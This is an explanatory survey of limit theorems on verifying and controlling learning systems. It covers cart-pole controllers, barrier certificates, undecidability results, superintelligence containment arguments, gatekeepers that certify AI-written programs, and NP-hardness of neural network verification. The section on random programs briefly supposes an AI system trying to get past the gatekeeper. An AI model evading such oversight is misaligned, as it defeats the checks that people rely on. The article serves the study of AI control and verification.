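# Limits on verifying and controlling learning systems in machine learning theory, control engineering and formal methods

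## What it means to verify or control a learning system, and what a limit theorem says

A learning system gets at least part of its behaviour from data, during training or in use. Language models and many robot controllers are learning systems. People who rely on such a system usually want assurance that it will do what it should, and a way to keep it doing so while it runs. Researchers in machine learning theory, control engineering and formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines) have worked on both problems for decades, and each field has its own limit theorems. A limit theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task, or that every such method needs at least a stated amount of time, data or bandwidth.

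Readers easily overestimate what these theorems prove, mostly because the conditions are contained in definitions that differ from field to field. Balancing a stick is a convenient example for distinguishing the definitions, since all three fields have worked on it.

### A stick, a cart and a trained controller

A stick standing on an open palm falls unless the hand keeps moving under it. Engineers model this as a pendulum pointing upward from a cart, and *Cascade PID Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart System* (2026) describes the model as a classic benchmark, in which one force on the cart must control both the cart's position and the stick's angle. A stick hanging downward needs no control, but an upright one is an unstable system, meaning that it moves away from the desired state unless something constantly corrects it.

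Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, simulated a cart and pole with a learned controller. The cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 m long, and there is a camera in front of them. One neural network was trained on 40,000 images to estimate the distance to a visible point on the pole. Fifty times a second, another network computed a push from the last 200 estimates. It learned its rule for doing so over up to 10,000 practice runs by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward was one point for every time step survived.

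Control means choosing inputs to a system over time so that its behaviour stays within a desired set. The network does this by feedback, setting each input from measurements of what the system has just done. A list of pushes fixed in advance would not work here, because even the smallest error at the start grows until the stick falls.

The wanted set comes from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Xu and colleagues ended a run early if the cart moved more than 0.6 m from the centre or the pole tilted more than 15 degrees, and they counted a run as a success if it lasted 500 steps, or ten seconds. Each run began from a random state close to upright and at rest. To turn this success criterion into a specification, one has to require that the cart and the pole stay within their limits for all 500 steps from *every* start in that range.

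Besides networks trained by trial and error, Xu and colleagues tested controllers computed from a fitted mathematical model. These tended to balance the pole perfectly when it started very near vertical and to lose it almost at once from other starting positions. In one setting, the median run lasted 3 steps while at least a quarter of the runs lasted the full 500, so an average score describes neither the short runs nor the full-length ones.

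The pendulum specification in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) is much looser. The network fails only when the pendulum dips below the horizontal or moves at an unsafe speed, so a controller could easily pass that rule and fail the 15-degree one. Verification shows only that a controller meets the specification as written, and neither rule limits how hard the controller may push, so a controller that satisfies both might still damage a real motor.

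### Checkers and certificates

Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, by proof, by testing or by checking evidence that someone else supplies. The trial-and-error controller of Xu and colleagues succeeded in all 100 test runs when it used a depth camera with the whole pole in view. Those runs are decent evidence of how it performs from random starts, but they don't prove that it succeeds from every start.

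A checker is a procedure that takes a controller and a specification and either approves or rejects. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Neither property is enough alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Difficulties arise when a checker must have both properties and also answer in reasonable time. A hundred test runs are not a sound checker for the specification above, because they can miss the one starting state that leads to a violation.

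A certificate is finite evidence that a system has a given property, in a form that a simple procedure can check. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) gives an example of a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never go beyond 30, with matching limits on its speed of rotation. A barrier certificate for this task is a function that assigns each state a number, which is negative at every permitted start, positive at every unsafe state, and can never rise through zero as the pendulum moves under the controller. If such a function exists, no run from a permitted start reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts. The checker only has to confirm these three conditions, without simulating any runs.

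Failure to find a certificate is much weaker evidence. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares two ways of training certificates for systems with random disturbances. On some systems with three to five variables, the newer method found a valid certificate and the older one did not, so the older method's failure was due to its search rather than the systems.

### How to read a limit theorem

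The meaning of a limit theorem depends on the class of systems it covers, the methods it rules out, and the order of its quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").

A simpler example than the stick is a single number x that should stay near zero. The controller picks an input u, and x changes at the rate bu, where b is either +1 or −1, as in a motorised hand whose wires may be crossed. The controller measures x but has no information about b. Suppose it uses a fixed rule u = −kx. If k is positive, x shrinks exponentially to zero when b = +1 and moves exponentially away from zero when b = −1. A negative k swaps the two cases, and k = 0 leaves x unchanged in both. So every rule of this form fails on at least one of the two systems, although each system has a rule that works.

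Now put two identical sticks side by side on one cart. *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) works through this case and concludes that nobody can balance two identical brooms on one hand. The reason takes one line. For small tilts θ₁ and θ₂, a push on the cart enters both sticks' equations in the same way, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

d²(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt² = (g/l)(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the sticks. The push does not appear in the equation, so unless the sticks start in exactly the same state, the difference between their tilts grows exponentially whatever the controller does. Every method therefore fails on this system, however much the controller has learned and however accurate its model of the sticks.

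The crossed-wires example has the form "∀M ∃S: M fails on S", where M is a method and S is a system. The two-brooms example has the form "∃S ∀M: M fails on S". The second statement implies the first, but inferring the second from the first is a tempting mistake. Finding out which hand one has is enough to solve the crossed-wires problem. No information helps with the brooms, so one has to change the system, for instance by using sticks of different lengths.

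Learning theory's no-free-lunch theorem is a similar kind of limit to the crossed-wires example. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports a textbook version: if a learner sees no more than half of the possible cases, there is some task on which its expected error exceeds one quarter, while another learner makes no error on that task. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) adds related results in which every learning method has a rival that succeeds in strictly more situations, so some methods are better than others but none is best. These results show that a learner needs some assumption about its task, and that the assumption will be wrong for some tasks. They don't show that any particular task is unlearnable.

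The class of methods a limit theorem covers needs as much scrutiny as its quantifiers. A fixed k fails on the crossed wires, but a rule that changes its own k can succeed. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), the control theorist Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system in a broad linear class when the sign of the input's effect was unknown. Nussbaum proved him wrong in 1983. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2025) gives the simplest form of the method. The controller applies u = N(k)x, lets k grow at the rate x², and uses a function such as N(k) = k sin √k, which swings between ever larger positive and negative values. As long as x is away from zero, k keeps growing, so N(k) eventually has the right sign and is large enough to stabilise the system. Then x shrinks, k stops growing, and the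 system settles.

So the obstacle applied only to fixed rules, not adaptive ones. But the adaptive rule guarantees only that x eventually gets to zero, and x moves away from zero while N(k) has the wrong sign. A controller with a 15-degree margin could violate its specification before x gets to zero.

Limit theorems also tend to concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instance in the class the theorem covers. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that, for certain classes of linear system, any algorithm for fitting a model from data needs, in the worst case, a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This result does not establish how often such hard instances occur in practice. They may be rare, but *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) reports that even common systems built like chains of integrators (each variable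 adding up the one before it, as position adds up speed) can show similar exponential behaviour.

### Four kinds of limit

Undecidability is the most absolute kind of limit. A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance in finite time. For example, if the stick's controller can be any computer program with unlimited memory, no single algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it will ever finish computing its first push. This is the halting problem. The limit is on an algorithm that must work for all programs, and for many individual programs the answer is easy to prove.

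When a problem is computationally hard, an algorithm for it exists but may take far too long. The standard label is NP-complete, which applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check but for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance, or expects to. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. In the stick example, the problem is to determine whether any sensor reading within a given range makes the network push the wrong way. If someone produces such a reading, running the network once confirms it. To rule out all such readings, a naive search goes through the on/off combinations of the network's units, and 32 units have more than four billion combinations.

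Lower bounds on data hold however much computing power is available. Sample complexity is the number of observations any method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. In the crossed-wires example, no data show whether the wires are crossed until the first push, so every controller needs at least one observation, and more if the sensor is noisy. The actual theorems use the same reasoning but require more observations.

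Conservation laws and trade-offs limit even a controller that knows its system exactly and computes instantly. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) explains one such trade-off using the task of balancing a stick. A controller that reduces the effect of sensor noise at some frequencies of wobble has to let it grow at others, just as pressing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. A quantity called Bode's integral describes this trade-off.

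Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such theorems into five groups. Four correspond roughly to the kinds above, under the names deduction, intractability, induction and trade-offs. The fifth, indistinguishability, covers cases where different systems produce the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. One can treat this as an infinite lower bound on the data needed. They also put uncontrollable systems in this group, which would include the two brooms. That fits less well, because the brooms fall even when the controller knows everything about them. They warn that some of the theorems they collected are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

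### Three questions about the same stick

A learning theorist asks how much data the balancer needs. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the controllers computed from a fitted model reached their best performance with only a few hundred data points. The trial-and-error networks took up to 10,000 practice runs but worked from a wider range of starting conditions. These figures apply to particular methods, while a theorem in learning theory would give the minimum amount of data that any method needs.

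Control engineers ask how well any feedback controller can perform, usually assuming that they already know the system. In Leong and Doyle's model of balancing a stick, the answer depends on the stick's length, the point on it that the eye follows, and the delay between seeing and moving, which they put at about 0.3 seconds for a person. Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones, and looking low on the stick makes balancing even harder. Their bound does not depend on the controller, so within their model it applies to both a brain and a neural network.

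In formal methods, the question is whether anyone can prove that the finished controller meets its specification. How it learned no longer matters, because the network's weights are fixed. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) takes a trained cart-and-pole controller and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to work out which states the system can reach. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) certifies that the pole's angle stays within a user-chosen limit as long as the angle sensor's error does not exceed a stated size.

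The questions these fields study are more connected than the fields themselves. Xu and colleagues hid the top of the pole so that the camera could follow only a lower point, which control theory predicts will make balancing harder for any controller. With exact measurements of that point, the trial-and-error network succeeded in every test run when the point was at 0.8 m and in none when it was at 0.7 m. The theory predicts a decline but not such a sharp one, because the theorem concerns the amplification of sensor noise, its bound rises gradually, and these runs had no sensor noise. Xu and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that in the harder settings only a nearly optimal controller earns a useful reward, so the network has little to learn from. If they are right, a limit from control engineering caused a shortage of training signal.

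## Deciding from its code whether a program is safe

Someone verifying a finished controller has its complete code, so lack of data is no longer the obstacle. The remaining difficulty depends on which programs the controller might be. If it could be any program with unlimited memory, no algorithm can correctly decide for every such program whether it is safe. The proof is short, and much of the dispute is about which real systems it applies to.

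### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input, meaning that it eventually stops. Suppose such an algorithm D existed. Then one could write a program G that takes a piece of code n and uses D to check whether n halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops at once if D outputs no. When G runs on its own code, it therefore halts exactly when D outputs that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

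If a program halts, anyone can still confirm this by running it until it stops, and the number of steps it took serves as a certificate. No matching system of certificates exists for programs that never halt. If one did, we could alternate between running a program and searching for its certificate until one of the two succeeded, and that procedure would be D.

Suppose a program is safe if it never executes one forbidden instruction, such as opening a vault. For any program p and input n, we can write a new program that simulates p on n and opens the vault when the simulation finishes. The new program is safe exactly when p never halts on n. An algorithm that could decide safety for every program could therefore decide halting, which no algorithm can do.

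*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted, although there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is short and easy to read, and running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong.

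This example is itself decidable, though, because one of two trivial algorithms, "print safe" and "print unsafe", gives the right answer for it, but nobody knows which.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves out

The same argument works for almost any forbidden act. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. The property is non-trivial if some but not all programs have it.

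The proof reuses the same trick. Suppose that a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let q be a program that has the property. Then the program "run p on n silently, then behave like q" has the property exactly when p halts on n.

Rice's theorem does not cover syntactic properties, which concern the code itself. It is easy to decide whether a program contains the instruction that opens the safe, and a program without that instruction cannot open it and is therefore safe. Checking the code can thus settle whether a program is safe in many cases, but not in all.

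The theorem also doesn't rule out correct answers for a restricted class of programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them are safe, and anyone can recognise one by reading it. A checker that can answer "don't know" can also be right whenever it gives a verdict, which makes it sound but not complete. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts any program, always gives a verdict, and is always right.

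### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues published the best-known application to AI, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in 2021. They model a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans, as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. Containment, as they define it, requires a function that blocks R when running it on D would harm humans and allows it otherwise, so the function has to predict harm. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every R and D, using a program called HaltHarm that runs an arbitrary program and then executes a routine that harms humans.

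To apply this to a superintelligence, they also assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

The article received wide press coverage, some of which portrayed it as a refutation of AI safety research. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also argues that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

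The objection about particular programs is not enough by itself, because HaltHarm is one particular program and no algorithm can decide for every input whether it does harm. The second objection does answer the theorem, even in a weaker form. An AI could run arbitrary programs internally and its safety would still be predictable, as long as nothing in those runs could trigger a harmful operation. For example, an interpreter with no connection to the outside world can simulate any program and is still safe. The theorem therefore depends on a link between the outcome of a simulation and a harmful act, not just on the ability to simulate programs.

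The definition of containment also requires letting harmless programs run, so a policy that prevents all harm by blocking every program doesn't count. A monitor that intercepts a forbidden instruction when a program tries to execute it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. This works if the forbidden act is opening a safe, but it would be much harder for harm to humans, which rarely corresponds to a single recognisable instruction.

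Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that restricted programs are of no use here because problems such as epidemics and climate change require a machine without such restrictions. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that they don't prove. They also accept that approximate methods might, at best, leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This conclusion is much weaker than the one in their title, and weaker than the general uncontrollability that some surveys infer from theorems of this kind.

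### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who reviews programs submitted by an AI assistant and must back every approval and every rejection with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Undecidability alone does not show which verdicts the gatekeeper cannot always certify, so Pérez-Acle treats approvals and rejections separately. Compliance with a requirement is confirmable if every compliant program has such a certificate and no other program does. Violation is confirmable if the same holds for programs that violate the requirement.

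| Requirement | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

The first row follows from the halting problem. If a program opens the safe, the step at which it does so is a certificate that it opens the safe, but no system of certificates covers every program that never opens the safe.

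Confidentiality requires two runs of the same program, one with a secret bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, to publish identical outputs. A program that publishes the bit only after some other program halts complies exactly when the other program never halts, so compliance is not confirmable. Violations are not confirmable either. Suppose a program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, and otherwise publishes "0" only after the other program halts. If the other program never halts, the outputs differ, but an observer cannot distinguish a run that will never publish from a slow one. This model assumes that the observer sees no timing, and a different observer could change the result.

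No procedure can confirm every violation of the requirement to answer every input, or every case of compliance with it, because either ability would make it possible to confirm whenever another program never halts. A program that answers only once the other program halts violates the requirement exactly when the other program never halts. A dif­ferent program simulates the other for n steps on input n, loops forever if it has halted by then, and answers otherwise. This program complies exactly when the other program never halts.

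Pérez-Acle also proves that a requirement on visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record of events can permanently establish that it has been met, and an algorithm can list the records that do so. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" qualifies, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Requirements of the form "never" or "always eventually" do not qualify, so someone who wants certifiable rules should require a visible act where possible.

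A sound rulebook (a checker that approves a program when it finds a valid certificate) therefore fails to approve some safe programs. One of them, q, is about as long as the rulebook. It searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would open the safe, and the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does that, so no certificate exists. q therefore searches forever without opening the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook never approves.

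The code of q is the rulebook's checking code plus a fixed wrapper, so a rulebook of n bits misses a safe program that is longer only by the constant length of the wrapper. This constant is substantial in practice. When Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the wrapper took up more than 900 characters. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case fixes only that case, because the enlarged rulebook has a new q that it misses.

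The same statement holds for confidentiality and for answering every input, but Pérez-Acle's proof for the second property needs a repair. The proof gives a counterexample to a rulebook that certifies programs as always answering. The counterexample is a program that searches for its own certificate, loops forever if it finds one and returns 0 otherwise. If there is no certificate, an unlimited search never ends, so the program never returns 0. The argument works if the program checks only the first n certificates on input n.

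### Time limits and random programs

Real systems limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, every requirement in the table becomes decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what happens. This leaves open whether the gatekeeper could get the answer faster by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that must always be right is, in the worst case, essentially no faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The argument uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker approves it, and does nothing otherwise. Any verdict that arrives well before the time limit T is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend a number of steps proportional to T on this program, although the program's code is only about log T bits long.

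Physical computers have finite memory, so it is possible in principle to decide what a program running on one will ever do. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so after 2^m steps it must have halted or repeated a state. But an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of these programs, and roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle ran simulations to find out how often the difficulty appears. The simulations tested each of eight checkers on a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half of the run and one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the code.

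Random programs were much easier to check. The sample had 2.2 million of them, with 4 to 24 instructions each, and about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that checked only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. With 16 steps it missed 2.9% of them, and with 128 or more it missed no unsafe programs in the sample. The median unsafe program first broke the rule between step 2 and step 6. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

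The confidentiality test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, however long it ran. In all of the wrongly rejected programs examined, the two runs published the same endless sequence but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other at any cut-off.

The simulations support the conclusion for random programs, but the error rates exclude programs whose true status the analysis could not determine, which are the most likely to be hard. Random sequences of instructions also do not resemble code that an AI system writes for a purpose, especially if the system is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

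### Accuracy, trust and a program that refers to its checker

A checker that abstains can always be right, so one might ask what it loses by abstaining. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, argue that it loses the ability to match human reasoning. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
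- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it finds a solution with some probability above zero.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. They build a program, here called G, that takes as input a program P and a trace, which is meant to record each step A took in judging P. G checks that the trace is genuine and that it ends with the verdict "well-behaved", and stops if either check fails. Otherwise, G runs P on the pair (P, trace) and returns something different from what P returns.

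If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because G runs P only when A has declared P well-behaved, and in that case P halts. But an accurate A can never declare G well-behaved. If it did, and G received its own code and the trace of that verdict as input, G would run itself on that same input and have to return something different from its own output. No program can do that, so the run would never end and A's verdict would be false. An accurate A must therefore abstain or give no answer on G, even though G halts on every input.

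So far, the human has proved only that G is well-behaved if A is accurate, and A might be able to prove the same. To conclude that G is well-behaved, someone has to trust A, that is, know or assume that it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to rest on a proof, on testing or on a mistake. So "provably solvable by a human" here means provable from the assumption that A is accurate. If A is accurate but nobody trusts it, nobody has the proof, and the theorem does not rule out A being human-level.

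The human's advantage comes more from being outside the system than from greater ability. A person can assume that A is accurate and correctly conclude that G halts. If A made the same assumption and output the same conclusion, that output would make the conclusion false. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could solve G as easily as the person does, although it would have its own version of G. Panigrahy and Sharan similarly note that retraining may improve A enough to solve the old G, but one can then write a new G for the improved system.

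Panigrahy and Sharan's argument differs from an older one by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel had shown that any sufficiently expressive formal system without contradictions leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas and Penrose argued that humans can see that these statements are true, so human mathematical insight must exceed that of any machine. A central objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that an accurate system misses something that people who trust it can prove, not that humans surpass every machine. Their definition of trust makes the disputed step an explicit assumption.

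The theorem also extends to programs that enter harmful states, as long as the checker always halts and does not enter such states itself. In a version with a time limit, for any T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps. A short proof that relies on trust shows that the program does not halt in that time, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" if it runs for less than about T steps. This is close to the time-limit result above, except that the system may now abstain.

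Human-level reasoning seems the least realistic requirement. A system would fail the definition even if it solved every problem humans have ever solved except for one program written about the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper rarely has to approve every safe program. It may have to approve some, such as those a business depends on, and may be able to reject many others with little harm. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can always reach a correct verdict if and only if there is a decidable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must approve and no unsafe programs. It doesn't matter which other safe programs the list includes.

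Several working systems fit this description, according to Pérez-Acle. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program also submits a proof of its safety, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Both systems reject some safe programs, and how many they reject depends on how crude the list is. On small finite models, where the exact answers are known, the simplest list admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

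Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also recommends attaching proofs, but bases this on a stronger impossibility claim. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In Hasan's model, x encodes one input to an AI system, the system's output and the policy the output should satisfy. Hasan proves that a fixed sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print x. That program would need only about log n bits plus a constant, which contradicts K(x) > n.

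Hasan then infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the unprovable statement is that an instance both complies and exceeds that complexity, and the complexity claim alone makes it unprovable. If the policy is that x must begin with a 1, half of all strings comply, many of them extremely complex, and reading the first digit certifies any of them. If the inference were valid, attaching proofs would not help, since verification in this model already means that a proof exists.

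### Networks with bounded inputs

Some trained networks map a fixed number of inputs to an output through a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Melo and colleagues point out that such a network always halts, and that if its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output. Its safety is therefore decidable, as long as a computer can evaluate the specification. The halting problem and Rice's theorem do not rule this out, because they concern arbitrary programs.

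The obstacle to checking a program by trying every input is the amount of work. The cart-and-pole controller described earlier computes each push from 200 distance estimates. If the computer stores each estimate as a 32-bit number, the input has 6,400 bits, and the number of possible inputs has more than 1,900 digits. Cleverer methods avoid trying every input, and how much work they can save is a question of computational complexity, not decidability.

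Melo and colleagues suggest avoiding the search. A filter can evaluate each output as it appears and replace any that violates the specification with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the specification, but it requires extra computation and may make the system less useful. They consider writing the specification the main difficulty.

Infinity can also enter a learning problem through the data. In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that sees random samples from an unknown distribution over finitely many points between 0 and 1 and must name a finite set of points containing nearly all of the probability. They proved that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that some number of samples, fixed in advance, is enough. The answer depends on whether there are finitely many sizes of infinity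 between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, which those axioms leave open.

"Undecidable" has a different meaning there, namely that the axioms don't settle a particular statement. The learner can be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could evaluate. The problem also disappears on an actual computer, which can represent only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so the learner could name all of them.

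The guarantee for a single network can be lost when the network becomes part of a larger program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, considers a language model that produces text until it generates an end marker. Nothing guarantees that the marker will appear, so engineers cap the length of the output. If they then put the model in an outer loop, as an agent that keeps acting on its own results, the combined program again has no guarantee of halting. A counter that stops the entire program after a fixed number of steps restores that guarantee. Melo and colleagues emphasise that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

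They also claim that once a system always halts, its other properties become decidable, but this is true only if its inputs are also bounded. Pérez-Acle gives the counterexample of a program that, on input n, returns 1 if another program halts within n steps and 0 if it does not. This program halts on every input, but it always returns 0 exactly when the other program never halts. An agent with a step limit and inputs of limited length avoids this problem.

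If an agent writes code and runs it without a time limit, checking the agent means checking the programs it writes, which can be any programs at all, even if the network inside the agent is a fixed and finite calculation. Limiting the programs' memory helps little. A program with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, and a checker that had to be right about every such program would need a number of steps of the same order in the worst case.

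## Proving a property of a trained neural network

Verifying a trained network with bounded inputs is hard because of the amount of computation required, not because the problem is undecidable. How much computation a clever method can save depends on the kind of network. For the most widely studied kind, the problem is NP-complete.

Given a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, verifying a network means proving that no allowed input produces a forbidden output. Linear inequalities usually describe both sets, for example "the other aircraft is at least 10 km away" or "the first output is larger than the second".

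### Two cases for every unit

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive and ReLU returns it unchanged, and inactive when z is negative and ReLU returns 0.

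Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear formula. Verification would then be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A ReLU unit makes the network nonlinear because its graph bends at zero. But if we know which units are active, the network is linear again.

Take a network with two ReLU units and two inputs between −1 and 1:

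f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the specification is that f never exceeds 2.5. There are four cases. If both units are active, f equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, f equals x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is active, f equals x₁ − x₂. Both expressions are also at most 2. If neither is active, f is 0. The specification therefore holds.

Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, each an easy linear program. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 ReLU units each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases per network. Many of these cases are impossible because no input produces that combination of active and inactive units. A good algorithm can discard large groups of impossible cases at once, but no known algorithm does this efficiently for every network.

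### Turning a logic problem into a network

Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that the problem is NP-complete. They did this by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. An example with three clauses is

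(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

To build a matching network, we write 1 for true and 0 for false and use three small pieces, called gadgets:

- Negation: NOT(a) = 1 − a
- Clause: OR(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- Conjunction: add up the outputs of all the clauses

The clause gadget outputs 0 if all three of its inputs are 0. If at least one input is 1, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the gadget outputs exactly 1. The conjunction reaches 3 only if all three clauses are true. With A true and the other variables false, each clause outputs 1 and the total is 3. If C is also true, the second clause receives three zeros and outputs 0, so the total is 2.

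If the forbidden output is a total of 3, the network can produce it exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other NP-complete problem.

This works when the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network's inputs are real numbers. If every input is ½, every negated input is also ½, so each clause adds up to 1½ and outputs 1. The total then equals the number of clauses even if the formula has no solution.

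Katz and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding another gadget to each input, meant to force x to within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and the specification requires the result to be between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. At x = ½, for instance, both terms are 0. Setting all inputs to ½ therefore still satisfies the specification, so the original construction would make every formula look satisfiable.

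Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. If the specification requires this output to be exactly zero, the inputs have to be 0 or 1 and the translation is correct. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error differently in an extended version of their paper.

NP-completeness also requires that solutions be quick to check. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange object that a real number can have endlessly many digits, so the argument needs a limit on the length of the guessed input, which the original paper doesn't give. They instead guess which units are active, which takes one bit per unit, and then solve the resulting linear program. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing limit, using the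 fact that any solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a reasonably short solution. The original claim was correct, although both halves of its proof had gaps.

The NP-complete problem is deciding whether any input produces a forbidden output. If one does, that input is a short certificate. Verification requires proving that no such input exists, which is a co-NP-complete problem. Most complexity theorists expect that some true statements of this kind have no short certificate. A compliant network, unlike an unrestricted program, always has a certificate of compliance because one can list all the cases, but it may be exponentially long.

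### Simple networks are hard too

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check) even for simple networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard if all weights and constants come from just three values, one positive, one negative and zero. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the problem is also hard for networks with narrow layers, starting at about the width where networks first become expressive.

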